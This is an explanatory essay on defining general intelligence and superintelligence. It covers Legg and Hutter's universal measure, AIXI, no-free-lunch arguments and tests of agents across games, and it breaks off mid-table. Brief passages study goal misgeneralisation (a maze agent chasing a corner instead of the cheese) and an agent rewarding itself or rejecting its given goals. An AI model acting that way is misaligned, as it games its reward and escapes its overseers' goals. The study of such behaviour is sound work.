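# General intelligence as good performance in new environments, and what "superintelligence" adds

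## What it means for an agent to do well in a new environment

Artificial intelligence researchers use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle many kinds of task, including kinds that a system has not met before. They usually contrast it with the ability to do one thing very well. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to cook a meal or keep a company's accounts, and playing more chess would not teach it to do either. An ordinary person plays worse chess but can learn all three. "Superintelligence" adds the claim that a system exceeds human beings by a wide margin in nearly every field.

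The best-known short definition of intelligence comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this is among the definitions closest to a consensus in the field. The definition leaves several questions open, including what counts as an environment, what makes one new, and who or what may change when the agent enters it.

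### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is. The agent then acts, and the environment returns the next observation and reward. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can.

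Legg and Hutter use reward to give the agent its goal, much as a dog trainer uses treats. The dog always wants treats, but the trainer can attach them to any trick. The alternatives are worse. If the designers built a goal into the agent, it could only ever have that one, and if they explained the goal in words, they would be assuming a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that using reward has a drawback. The agent must find out what the task is as well as how to do it, and we can't tell from a poor score which of the two it failed at.

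In their example of a betting game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the sight of the coins is the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, the most any player can expect.

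Now suppose someone swaps in coins that each land heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in 18 per cent, so the player who always guesses "one" falls to 18 cents a round. A player who keeps a tally of past tosses and guesses whichever number of heads has come up most often soon earns about 81 cents. Neither player received new instructions, but the second is a learning agent, meaning that its later behaviour changes because of what it has observed.

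How well an agent does also depends on when we measure it. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000. The same issue makes it hard to say whether a child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly but cannot yet do much. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence is adapting as quickly as the problem allows, because solving a problem at once mostly shows experience, and solving it in the very long run may show only the patience to try everything.

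### Narrow competence, and where the term "AGI" came from

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, is the stock example of narrow competence, which is high performance on one task or a small family of tasks with little transfer to others. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, a simpler game on the same board. Deep Blue played chess very well but had almost no generality, which concerns how widely an agent's competence extends across tasks.

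A wide range of skills is easy to fake, however. A company could bundle separate programs for chess, recipes and bookkeeping and sell them as one machine with three skills. Legg and Hutter make this point about IQ tests. A computer might earn a respectable score by using one algorithm for shapes, another for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. We do not worry about this with human candidates, because no human is built that way.

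An agent's builders cannot have put in the answer to a task they could not foresee, so new tasks test the agent's own ability. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to deal with possibilities that "cannot be wholly anticipated". The essay on Deep Blue gives the example of Alice and Beth, who have both moved to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, and a test limited to those routes could rank her first. But Beth will do better when they both have to go somewhere else, and she will also be better at avoiding the rush hour, which neither of them practised.

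The term "artificial general intelligence", for machines with this kind of breadth, is about twenty years old. In the research volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) contrasted it with "narrow AI", by which they meant programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They considered most of the field's work to be narrow AI. They loosely defined artificial general intelligence as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. They granted that the term was not fully well defined. Legg and Hutter's definition is based only on results and does not require self-understanding.

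The term "artificial general intelligence" has two origins, which gave it different meanings. In a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the book *Artificial General Intelligence* had the working title "Real AI", that he asked friends for something less controversial in about 2002, and that Shane Legg suggested the current title. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article. Gubrud's definition, as quoted by a contributor to Stack Exchange, covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in place of human intelligence in industrial or military operations. Gubrud thus defined the term by comparison with humans, but Goertzel and Pennachin thought "human-level" a poor description because human abilities are so uneven.

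Goertzel also says he avoided the older phrase "strong AI" because it made everyone else's work sound weak, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Intelligence here means what a system can do, and whether the system has experiences is a separate question.

### What has to stay the same

People often add that the agent must cope with a new environment "without rule changes". This condition is ambiguous, because the "rules" might be the program the designers wrote, the weights a neural network learned in training, or how the environment itself works.

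The designers write a learning agent once and then leave it alone. The agent may change through its own experience, but nobody rewrites or retunes it for the next environment. This restriction matters because the performance of such agents can vary greatly with settings that engineers choose by hand, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If an engineer picks new settings for every environment, the engineer is doing some of the adapting.

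A stricter condition also rules out further training once the test begins. Most current agents are neural networks, so this means keeping their parameters fixed. These are the many numbers that training adjusts and on which an agent's behaviour depends. The survey by Kirk and colleagues concerns agents tested this way, partly because auditors who have checked a model for safety would have to check it again after every update.

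An agent can still learn with frozen parameters, though. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks without changes to their network, which receives a record of the agent's past observations and actions along with each new observation. Their results improve as the record grows. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised solutions cannot explain this improvement, because the new tasks can differ drastically from those in training. The only plausible explanation seems to be that the network carries out some learning procedure as it reads the record. The coin player with the tally is a toy version of this, since the tally changes while the rule "guess whatever has come up most often" stays the same.

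The remaining possibility concerns the environment, which may be new in its details while working exactly as it did in training. Many tests are of this sort. In Procgen, a set of games from OpenAI, a program generates the levels of each game from a number called a seed. The standard procedure, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then test it on the full range of levels. Researchers often report the difference between the two results,

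GenGap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, test levels),

where π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and R is the average total reward it collects. A small gap is no proof of ability, since an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero. Still, the test is not trivial. Agents trained on a single unvarying environment have often failed when researchers altered it only slightly.

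An agent can succeed in new environments without having learned the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with a Procgen game in which a mouse must find a piece of cheese in a maze, and every level has a different layout of walls. The game was changed so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. An agent that has only learned to reach that corner will find the cheese in mazes it has never seen, as long as the cheese stays there. When the cheese was then placed at random, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner, even though the mouse moved as before, walls still blocked it and reaching the cheese still earned the reward.

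Varying the cheese's location during training helps, but only gradually. The same team placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps, and the agent kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five patch. In unfamiliar mazes, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Even an agent that found the cheese wherever it lay would have shown only that it could run mazes. Deep Blue could pass a similar test, since nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that is new to the machine, though the rules never change.

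The first condition, that designers leave the program alone while it faces different kinds of environments, matters most for general intelligence. Humans also meet this condition. Learning accounting changes a person's brain, but nobody thinks this disqualifies the person from being generally intelligent. Requiring frozen parameters would rule out the ordinary way humans learn.

Even so, an agent can only do well in new environments that share some structure with the information it already has. Kirk and colleagues note that one can easily devise environments in which nothing learned in training is useful, and that getting better in some settings may mean getting worse in others. The dispute is about how wide a range of new environments the agent must handle.

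### Evidence, definition and degree

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that he personally thought we were there. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Someone who disagrees with them might therefore be objecting that the model's performance is weak evidence of general intelligence, that general intelligence is not a matter of performance at all, or that it is and the model does not perform well enough.

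The difference between the first two objections also appears in the long debate over the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes several things that a pass might establish. A pass might be logically sufficient for intelligence, so that nothing unintelligent could possibly pass. Or it might only make intelligence more probable, especially after many long sessions with skilled judges, with the conclusion always open to correction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing himself considered a pass sufficient but thought a failure proved nothing. Since an intelligent machine can fail the test, the test does not define intelligence.

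Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile two attitudes that seem to conflict. Philosophers mostly think the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine passed a full version of it, refusing to call the machine intelligent would seem to show "nothing but our orneriness". The two attitudes are consistent if we treat passing as very strong evidence of intelligence, as smoke is of fire, but not as what intelligence consists in.

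Legg and Hutter take the other side. They call their approach "unabashedly functional", meaning that an agent that succeeds across a wide enough range of environments is intelligent by definition, however it does so. The two sides disagree about whether a discovery about a machine's insides could change the verdict while its performance in every environment stayed the same. If a hidden human had been controlling the machine remotely, both sides would stop calling the machine intelligent, because it never performed the tasks itself. The hard case is a machine that does perform them, but by a method that seems to involve no intelligence at all. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which answers from a stored table.

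Generality is a matter of degree, and even humans are not perfectly general. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* notes that we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier problem. If "generally intelligent" required complete generality, it would exclude humans, but if it required only some transfer between tasks, it would include a program that played several board games. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from mastery of one related set of tasks, such as board games, through several domains and then most human cognitive domains, to all of them. Two people could agree about where a system stands on that scale and still disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent.

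People might disagree about how general an agent is, because the scale counts domains and someone has to decide whether chess and Go are two domains or one, and whether cooking counts for as much as mathematics. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and it offers no way of quantifying environments that would yield one. Legg and Hutter tried to do the counting by rule. Their formal measure adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

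## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter developed their one-sentence definition from a survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which lists 70 of other people's definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 17 from AI researchers. Many of them seem to have little in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, defined intelligence in terms of good sense and adapting to circumstances. Lewis Terman, who produced the American version of Binet's test, defined it in terms of abstract thinking, and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

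Even so, three features kept coming up: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Together these make up the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter's summary of the 70 definitions is selective. One of these, a statement signed by 52 experts, lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter leave such abilities out because they regard them as causes of intelligence, so a machine that succeeded by other means would count just as well. They also drop a condition that four of the AI researchers included, that an intelligent system must manage with limited time, knowledge or computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call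 the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Dropping this condition matters because the agent at the top of their scale has unlimited computing power.

The sentence also relies on the vague word "wide". *On the universal definition of intelligence* warns that terms such as "broad" or "complex" make a definition imprecise because readers can interpret them as they like. Legg and Hutter's formula is an attempt to replace "wide" with numbers.

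### The formula, term by term

The formula has to settle what counts as success, which environments to include and how much each of them should count.

Legg and Hutter measure success by total reward, which can be infinite if rewards go on forever. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed rate. At a rate of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead, so an agent has little reason to plan further than about 20 steps. Whatever rate we choose, some tasks need more foresight than it encourages, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on the rate. They therefore admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. How each environment spreads its rewards over time then determines how much early success matters compared with late success. They write V(π,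 μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could describe, given unlimited time and memory. These environments can involve chance, because a very short program can state the probabilities of a fair coin's tosses even though no program can predict the results. Legg and Hutter leave out environments that no program can describe, since nobody could run a test in one, and they argue that the measure loses little by this because no known law of physics is incomputable.

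The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop will print it. A long random string has high complexity, since there is hardly any way to produce it except to spell it out. To apply this to environments, we put all of them in a numbered list and take K(μ) to be the length of the shortest program that produces μ's number. Each extra bit halves the weight, so that an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). The score of agent π is

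Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. Legg and Hutter call Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) the agent's universal intelligence. They use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1 as well.

The preference for simple environments is a form of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. Almost everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. An agent in an unknown environment always has to make this kind of guess, because many environments fit what it has seen so far. Since simpler environments get more weight, agents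 that guess the simple ones do better on average.

More intelligent agents do not do better every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth a sensible player has settled on yes. The player does not know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the sensible player knew.

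Legg and Hutter weight environments by the length of their shortest description, regardless of how hard it is to do well in them. A complex environment can be easy. For example, it could have a huge number of rules and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### How the formula ranks some agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Above it comes an agent that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, picks the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This agent can find many regularities but misses some very simple ones. For example, it can't learn to alternate between "up" and "down" when an environment rewards that, because its table doesn't record its own last move. A version that remembers the last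 two steps will find the pattern. On a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and gets a much larger one. The version with memory would still fail there, but an agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb.

Deep Blue ranks below even the simple table-keeper. The rules of chess take many bits to describe, so perfect play adds very little to its score, and it gains almost nothing from simple patterns that the table-keeper would pick up. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) concludes that the field had gone backwards by this measure, because early AI researchers built general systems that could do simple things, while their successors built specialised systems that could do difficult things.

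### Three environments and two reference machines

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game whose shortest program is 2 bits long, a maze whose shortest program is 4 bits, and chess, at 10 bits. Real programs would be far longer, but the arithmetic would be the same. The weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1024. One agent is perfect at chess and earns nothing elsewhere, a second earns half the available reward in all three environments, and a third is perfect at the coin game and earns nothing elsewhere.

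| Agent | Score with the coin game at 2 bits and chess at 10 | Score with chess at 2 bits and the coin game at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect at chess only | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Half the reward everywhere | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Perfect at the coin game only | 0.25 | 0.001 |

In the middle column, the broad agent scores about 160 times as high as the chess specialist, as Legg and Hutter would wish. But the coin-game specialist, which is just as narrow, beats the broad agent, because the formula adds up weighted success without rewarding breadth itself. The coin game carries about 80 per cent of the total weight, so an agent would need to earn about 0.8 in every environment to match the coin-game specialist.

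The full sum is less lopsided than this, because there are many more long programs than short ones, and their combined weight can be large even though each has little. But the total is finite, so some finite list of environments carries 99 per cent of it. An agent that excelled on that list could score highly even if it failed in all the infinitely many others.

The right-hand column swaps the lengths of the coin game and chess. This is possible because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity depends on which reference machine (a general-purpose computer in the mathematical sense) someone chooses, and a task that takes ten bits to describe on one machine may take two on another. After the swap, the chess specialist comes first, even though none of the agents has changed.

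Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of any environment. A program written for one machine can run on the other with an emulator in front of it, and the emulator has the same length whatever the program. This constant matters here because it is in an exponent, though mathematicians often treat such constants as harmless. The 8-bit difference in the example changes a weight by a factor of 256.

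We can modify any reference machine, not just a toy example, to produce this kind of reversal. The new machine reads one extra bit at the start. If the bit is 0, it outputs the number for chess and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. No environment's shortest program grows by more than one bit, but chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2. The weights of all the other environments add up to less than 1/2. An agent that earned the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere would therefore outscore an agent that mastered every other environment but earned nothing at chess.

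Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They propose using a simple machine, which rules out one with chess built in, and they expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. This seems a fair answer to the most contrived cases. But it needs a way to say which machines are simple without relying on yet another machine, and they grant that nobody had found an elegant one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that the score is subjective, because an unlucky or hostile choice of machine can give almost any behaviour a high score.

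So the measure captures generality only if the weights are spread over environments in a way we find reasonable. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid the judgements that go into an IQ test, such as how many points to give to vocabulary and how many to shapes. Whoever picks the reference machine makes the same kind of decision, but less visibly. An agent that does well nearly everywhere keeps its position when the machine changes. The broad agent in the table scores 0.157 in both columns, and an agent that earned 0.9 in every environment would beat both specialists under any assignment of the three lengths.

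### No free lunch

No agent can do well in every environment, however. Suppose an agent must predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. If every sequence counts equally, half of the sequences that share any given beginning continue with 0 and half with 1. Every prediction method is therefore right half the time on average, including one that always says 0 and one that always predicts a break in the pattern so far. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show similarly that no method of searching for the best solution to a problem beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all problems. Some critics took this to show that universal intelligence is impossible.

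Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure does not use. A sequence of nothing but zeros has a very short program, so a predictor that learns to predict it gains more than it loses on an irregular sequence that begins the same way.

The answer is correct, but the two objections are more serious when combined. If no agent is better than another under equal weights, then any difference in intelligence between agents under Υ comes from the unequal weights, which depend on the reference machine. An agent has to favour some environments over others to be intelligent at all, and the mathematics does not determine which ones. Bill Hibbard connected the two objections in his 2009 paper *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. He proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure and argued that the measure is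 biased unless we constrain the reference machine.

We may still have good reason to favour simple environments. Our world has many regularities that people can describe briefly, and an agent that expected none would do badly here. But this reason comes from experience of our world, so it supports only a claim about intelligence in worlds like ours, which is narrower than "universal" suggests.

Even with the weights in place, every program fails on some sequence. Legg notes that for any predictor there is a sequence in which the next digit is always the one the predictor thought least likely. If the predictor is a program, a second program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. The second program is only a few bits longer than the predictor, so for any short predictor, a short program can generate a sequence that it gets wrong at every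 digit.

### AIXI, the "super intelligent agent"

Legg and Hutter's scale has a maximum, and Hutter had described the agent that reaches it before the scale existed. A simpler case is an agent that already knows its environment and so has nothing to learn. It can work through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards, then take the first step of the best plan. No agent can do better in that environment, but this one may be useless in others.

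In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff had worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing what produces it, by combining the predictions of all possible programs and giving more weight to the shorter ones. In the late 1990s Hutter extended this from agents that only watch to agents that act. His agent, AIXI, makes the same exhaustive plan as the agent that knows its environment, but it puts a mixture of all computable environments in place of the true one:

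ξ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν,

where ν runs through the environments. As AIXI gains experience, the environments that made its observations unlikely lose their share of the mixture.

In the earlier example with three environments, AIXI starts by assigning probabilities of about 80 per cent to the coin game, 20 per cent to the maze and 0.3 per cent to chess. If its first observation could not occur in the coin game, the probabilities become 98.5 per cent for the maze and 1.5 per cent for chess, so AIXI plans mostly for the maze. If the second observation is a chessboard, it plans for chess from then on, without ever being told which environment it is in. AIXI gets the highest possible score, at least in a version without discounting, because it maximises its expected reward under the same weights that Υ uses to average over environments.

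AIXI unsurprisingly comes first by its own measure. Hutter also proved results about performance in individual environments, and Legg explains what they establish and their limits. One result is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak property, because many agents may have it and all of them could still do badly. Leike and Hutter later showed that every way of behaving, however foolish, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

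A stronger result concerns long-run performance. If there is a single agent whose performance in every environment of some class eventually approaches that of an agent built with full knowledge of that environment, then a version of AIXI whose mixture covers just that class will do the same. Legg shows that such classes include several standard AI problems, such as classifying examples and playing the same game repeatedly. In most of these cases, learning is possible because an agent can always recover from a mistake and try something else.

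No such guarantee is possible where mistakes are permanent. Legg describes an environment, taken from Hutter, with two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, and no way back from either. An agent built for this environment goes to heaven, but AIXI has to guess and can't correct a wrong choice. Legg's defence is that every general agent faces the same difficulty, since no agent can choose correctly both here and in an identical environment with the doors switched without being told which is which. This is true, but it means that "optimal" here only means as good as a general agent could be, which may be much worse than an agent with the right prior knowledge.

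The long-run result also leaves open how long the run must be. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, ten bits are enough to identify it, but an agent without this information will press the wrong button about 500 times on average before finding it, and each extra bit doubles that average. For predicting sequences, Solomonoff's method has a far better guarantee, since its total error grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Legg shows that no similar guarantee is possible for agents in general and calls the lack of results on speed "a significant weakness in the theory of universal agents".

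The abstract of the thesis nonetheless describes AIXI as "a theoretical model of a super intelligent agent", given its generality and performance. Legg and Hutter use the same phrase in their list of examples, which runs from a random agent through the table-keeper to "a very intelligent agent" and then "a super intelligent agent". "Super" marks the top of the scale, on which the table-keeper is near the bottom, and does not imply a new kind of ability or a comparison with human beings. They do not know where a human would come on this scale. People would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

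A machine that far surpassed every human in every field would normally count as superintelligent, and someone might build one. In this vocabulary, however, any machine that scores below AIXI is only very intelligent. AIXI's score is the upper limit for all possible machines, and nobody can build AIXI because it needs infinite computing power. To get the usual meaning from the scale, we would have to mark a point on it somewhere above human beings. A definition proposed in 2026 does use the score to define superintelligence.

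### Goals from outside, and bodies that do not count

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the rewards. But real rewards seem to belong on the agent's side, since the pain of touching a hot stove, for example, comes from the person's own nervous system. Legg and Hutter reply that putting rewards there would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, much as a person might take drugs. They accept that a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. They fold the goal system into the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

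The simplification seems harmless for a test in which examiners set the tasks, but it limits what we can infer from the score. An agent that could solve every problem but cared about something other than its reward would get a low score. Legg and Hutter accept this because, they argue, intelligence that an agent never applies to any goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. But if an agent pursued goals of its own, its intelligence might be plainly visible, and matter a great deal, to people who watched what it did outside the test. Υ measures how well an agent pursues the goals it is given, not how well it chooses goals or whether it will accept the given ones.

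The formal version of the definition excludes money and physical strength, which a measure of achieving goals might seem to count as intelligence because they help people achieve goals. In the formal version, the agent only chooses actions. Its arms and bank account, if it has any, belong to the environment, and every agent faces the same set of environments. In an environment that simulates a millionaire's business, for example, each agent gets the millionaire's money. The score therefore compares how well agents choose when their means are equal. It does not measure how much power a particular machine has in the actual world, where means are very unequal.

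Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, ignores how much computation an agent uses. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change while the agent computes its next move. An agent that needs a century of calculation for each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves at once, or that looks them up in a stored table like Block's machine. Legg and Hutter do point out that Υ rewards agents for learning from few observations, since agents that need more observations lose reward while they learn. François Chollet's later measure of how efficiently a system learns differs from theirs by accounting for how much prior knowledge and experience the system was given.

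### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate this measure. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output, so even the weight of a single environment may be impossible to calculate, and the sum has infinitely many terms. *On the universal definition of intelligence* similarly criticizes most definitions of intelligence as impractical for testing.

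Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice statisticians run a set of tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and we would have to call it random. The comparison is useful for intelligence but limited. Failing one of these tests proves that a sequence is not random, whereas a poor result in a few environments proves little about an agent's total score over all of them.

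The obvious way to estimate Υ is to generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by the programs' lengths. Testers could also start with the shortest programs, which carry the most weight, and work upwards. Legg and Hutter would then wipe the agent's memory between environments so that it could not cheat by learning their order. Legg reports that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested letting the agent keep its memory instead. Learning across environments would then be part of the ability measured rather than cheating. An intelligent agent would adapt to the quirks of the reference machine, so the choice of machine would matter less.

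A test also needs a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. One candidate is Leonid Levin's measure, which depends on how long a program runs as well as how long it is. This also fits the ordinary sense of complexity, since we would hardly call a process simple if its short program had to run for a billion years. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure in the C-test of the late 1990s, which asks people to continue letter sequences of known complexity. Examples are a, d, g, j (the answer is m, and the complexity is 9) and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d, and the complexity is 14). He and his colleagues tried the test on people and got plausible results. Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive, since the person predicts what comes next but cannot affect it. They argue that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

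In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test that draws environments according to their complexity, as Legg and Hutter's definition suggests, and adjusts their difficulty to the agent's level. The examiner can stop at any time and read off a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test has run. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed the test for both very slow and very fast agents, so unlike Legg and Hutter, they had to decide how to handle the time an agent takes to think.

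## One learning program on many games, and trained agents in unseen worlds

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to draw test environments from a mathematical distribution. Most researchers who have tested one program in many environments have used games instead, since games already come with a score and a list of permitted actions. Several kept their program's rules the same for each new game, but some of them used the same code to train a new network for every game, while others also froze the trained network and changed only the game.

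### Programs that receive the rulebook

The International General Game Playing Competition has taken place since 2005. As Jeremy Hsu described it in IEEE Spectrum in 2015, each program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game, perhaps a variant of chess, in a formal notation called Game Description Language. The rules of chess take about four pages in this notation. The program has five or ten minutes to analyse the rules and then one minute for each move.

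The programmers don't know which games will come up, so they can only write general strategies. The earliest programs favoured moves that left themselves many options and their opponents few. This is often sensible, but it would lose a game in which the first player to run out of moves wins. From 2007, programs tested each available move by playing the rest of the game at random many times, then chose the move that led to the most wins. The 2015 champions made better use of the opening minutes by processing the rules so that they could play more efficiently later. Programs struggled against human players in a side contest in 2005, but according to Hsu, humans had not beaten them since.

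In this competition, the code stays the same from game to game, but the program receives the rules of each new game and only has to work out what follows from them. A win therefore shows that the program can plan in many environments, but not that it could have learned how they work on its own. Michael Genesereth, a Stanford computer scientist, asks whether the intelligence of a game-playing program lies in the program or in the programmer who invented its recipe. The competition provides part of the answer, because the programmer contributes nothing about the particular game. But the programmer still chose the method of random trials, which suits games with clear rules and a definite end.

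### One design, trained afresh for each game

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, describes a DeepMind agent that played 49 games made for an Atari home console of the 1970s and 1980s. The agent received only the picture on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated how many points each joystick action would eventually bring, and the training program adjusted the network's parameters as the results came in. The team used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for all 49 games.

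However, they trained a separate network for each game. Each network started with random parameters and trained for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. In 29 of the 49 games, the agents scored more than 75 per cent as much as a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

Two DeepMind systems from 2020 extended this work. Agent57 was the first to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a larger Atari collection. It could vary how much it explored, which helped in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. The hardest game took nearly 80 billion frames of training, or over 40 years of play at the console's normal speed.

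MuZero played Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had the rules of the board games and could use them to look ahead exactly. MuZero looked ahead using a model it had learned, which predicted rewards, promising moves and eventual results. It matched AlphaZero without being given the rules for how the pieces moved, though it was still told which moves were legal in the current position. In the median Atari game, its lead over random play was about 20 times the human player's. But it scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, while Agent57 passed the human score in every Atari game tested. Agent57 is therefore better evidence of breadth, even though MuZero's typical scores were higher.

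Both systems still trained a separate network for each game. The general game players were given the rules of a game they had never played, whereas MuZero learned from vast experience without being given the rules. The phrase "without rule changes" could describe either of them.

### Small changes to Breakout

In Breakout, one of the Atari games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested what a trained agent had learned from the game. They trained the agent on a standard version using A3C, a faster successor to the method of the 2015 Atari agent, then froze its network and altered the game. In one version the paddle sat a few pixels higher, and in another a wall stood in the middle of the screen. The ball bounced as before, and breaking bricks still earned points.

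The team compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns small cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. They gave the Schema Network a list of the objects on the screen, so to make the comparison fairer, they also trained a version of A3C that received object labels along with the picture.

| Altered version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and labels | Schema Network |
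|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
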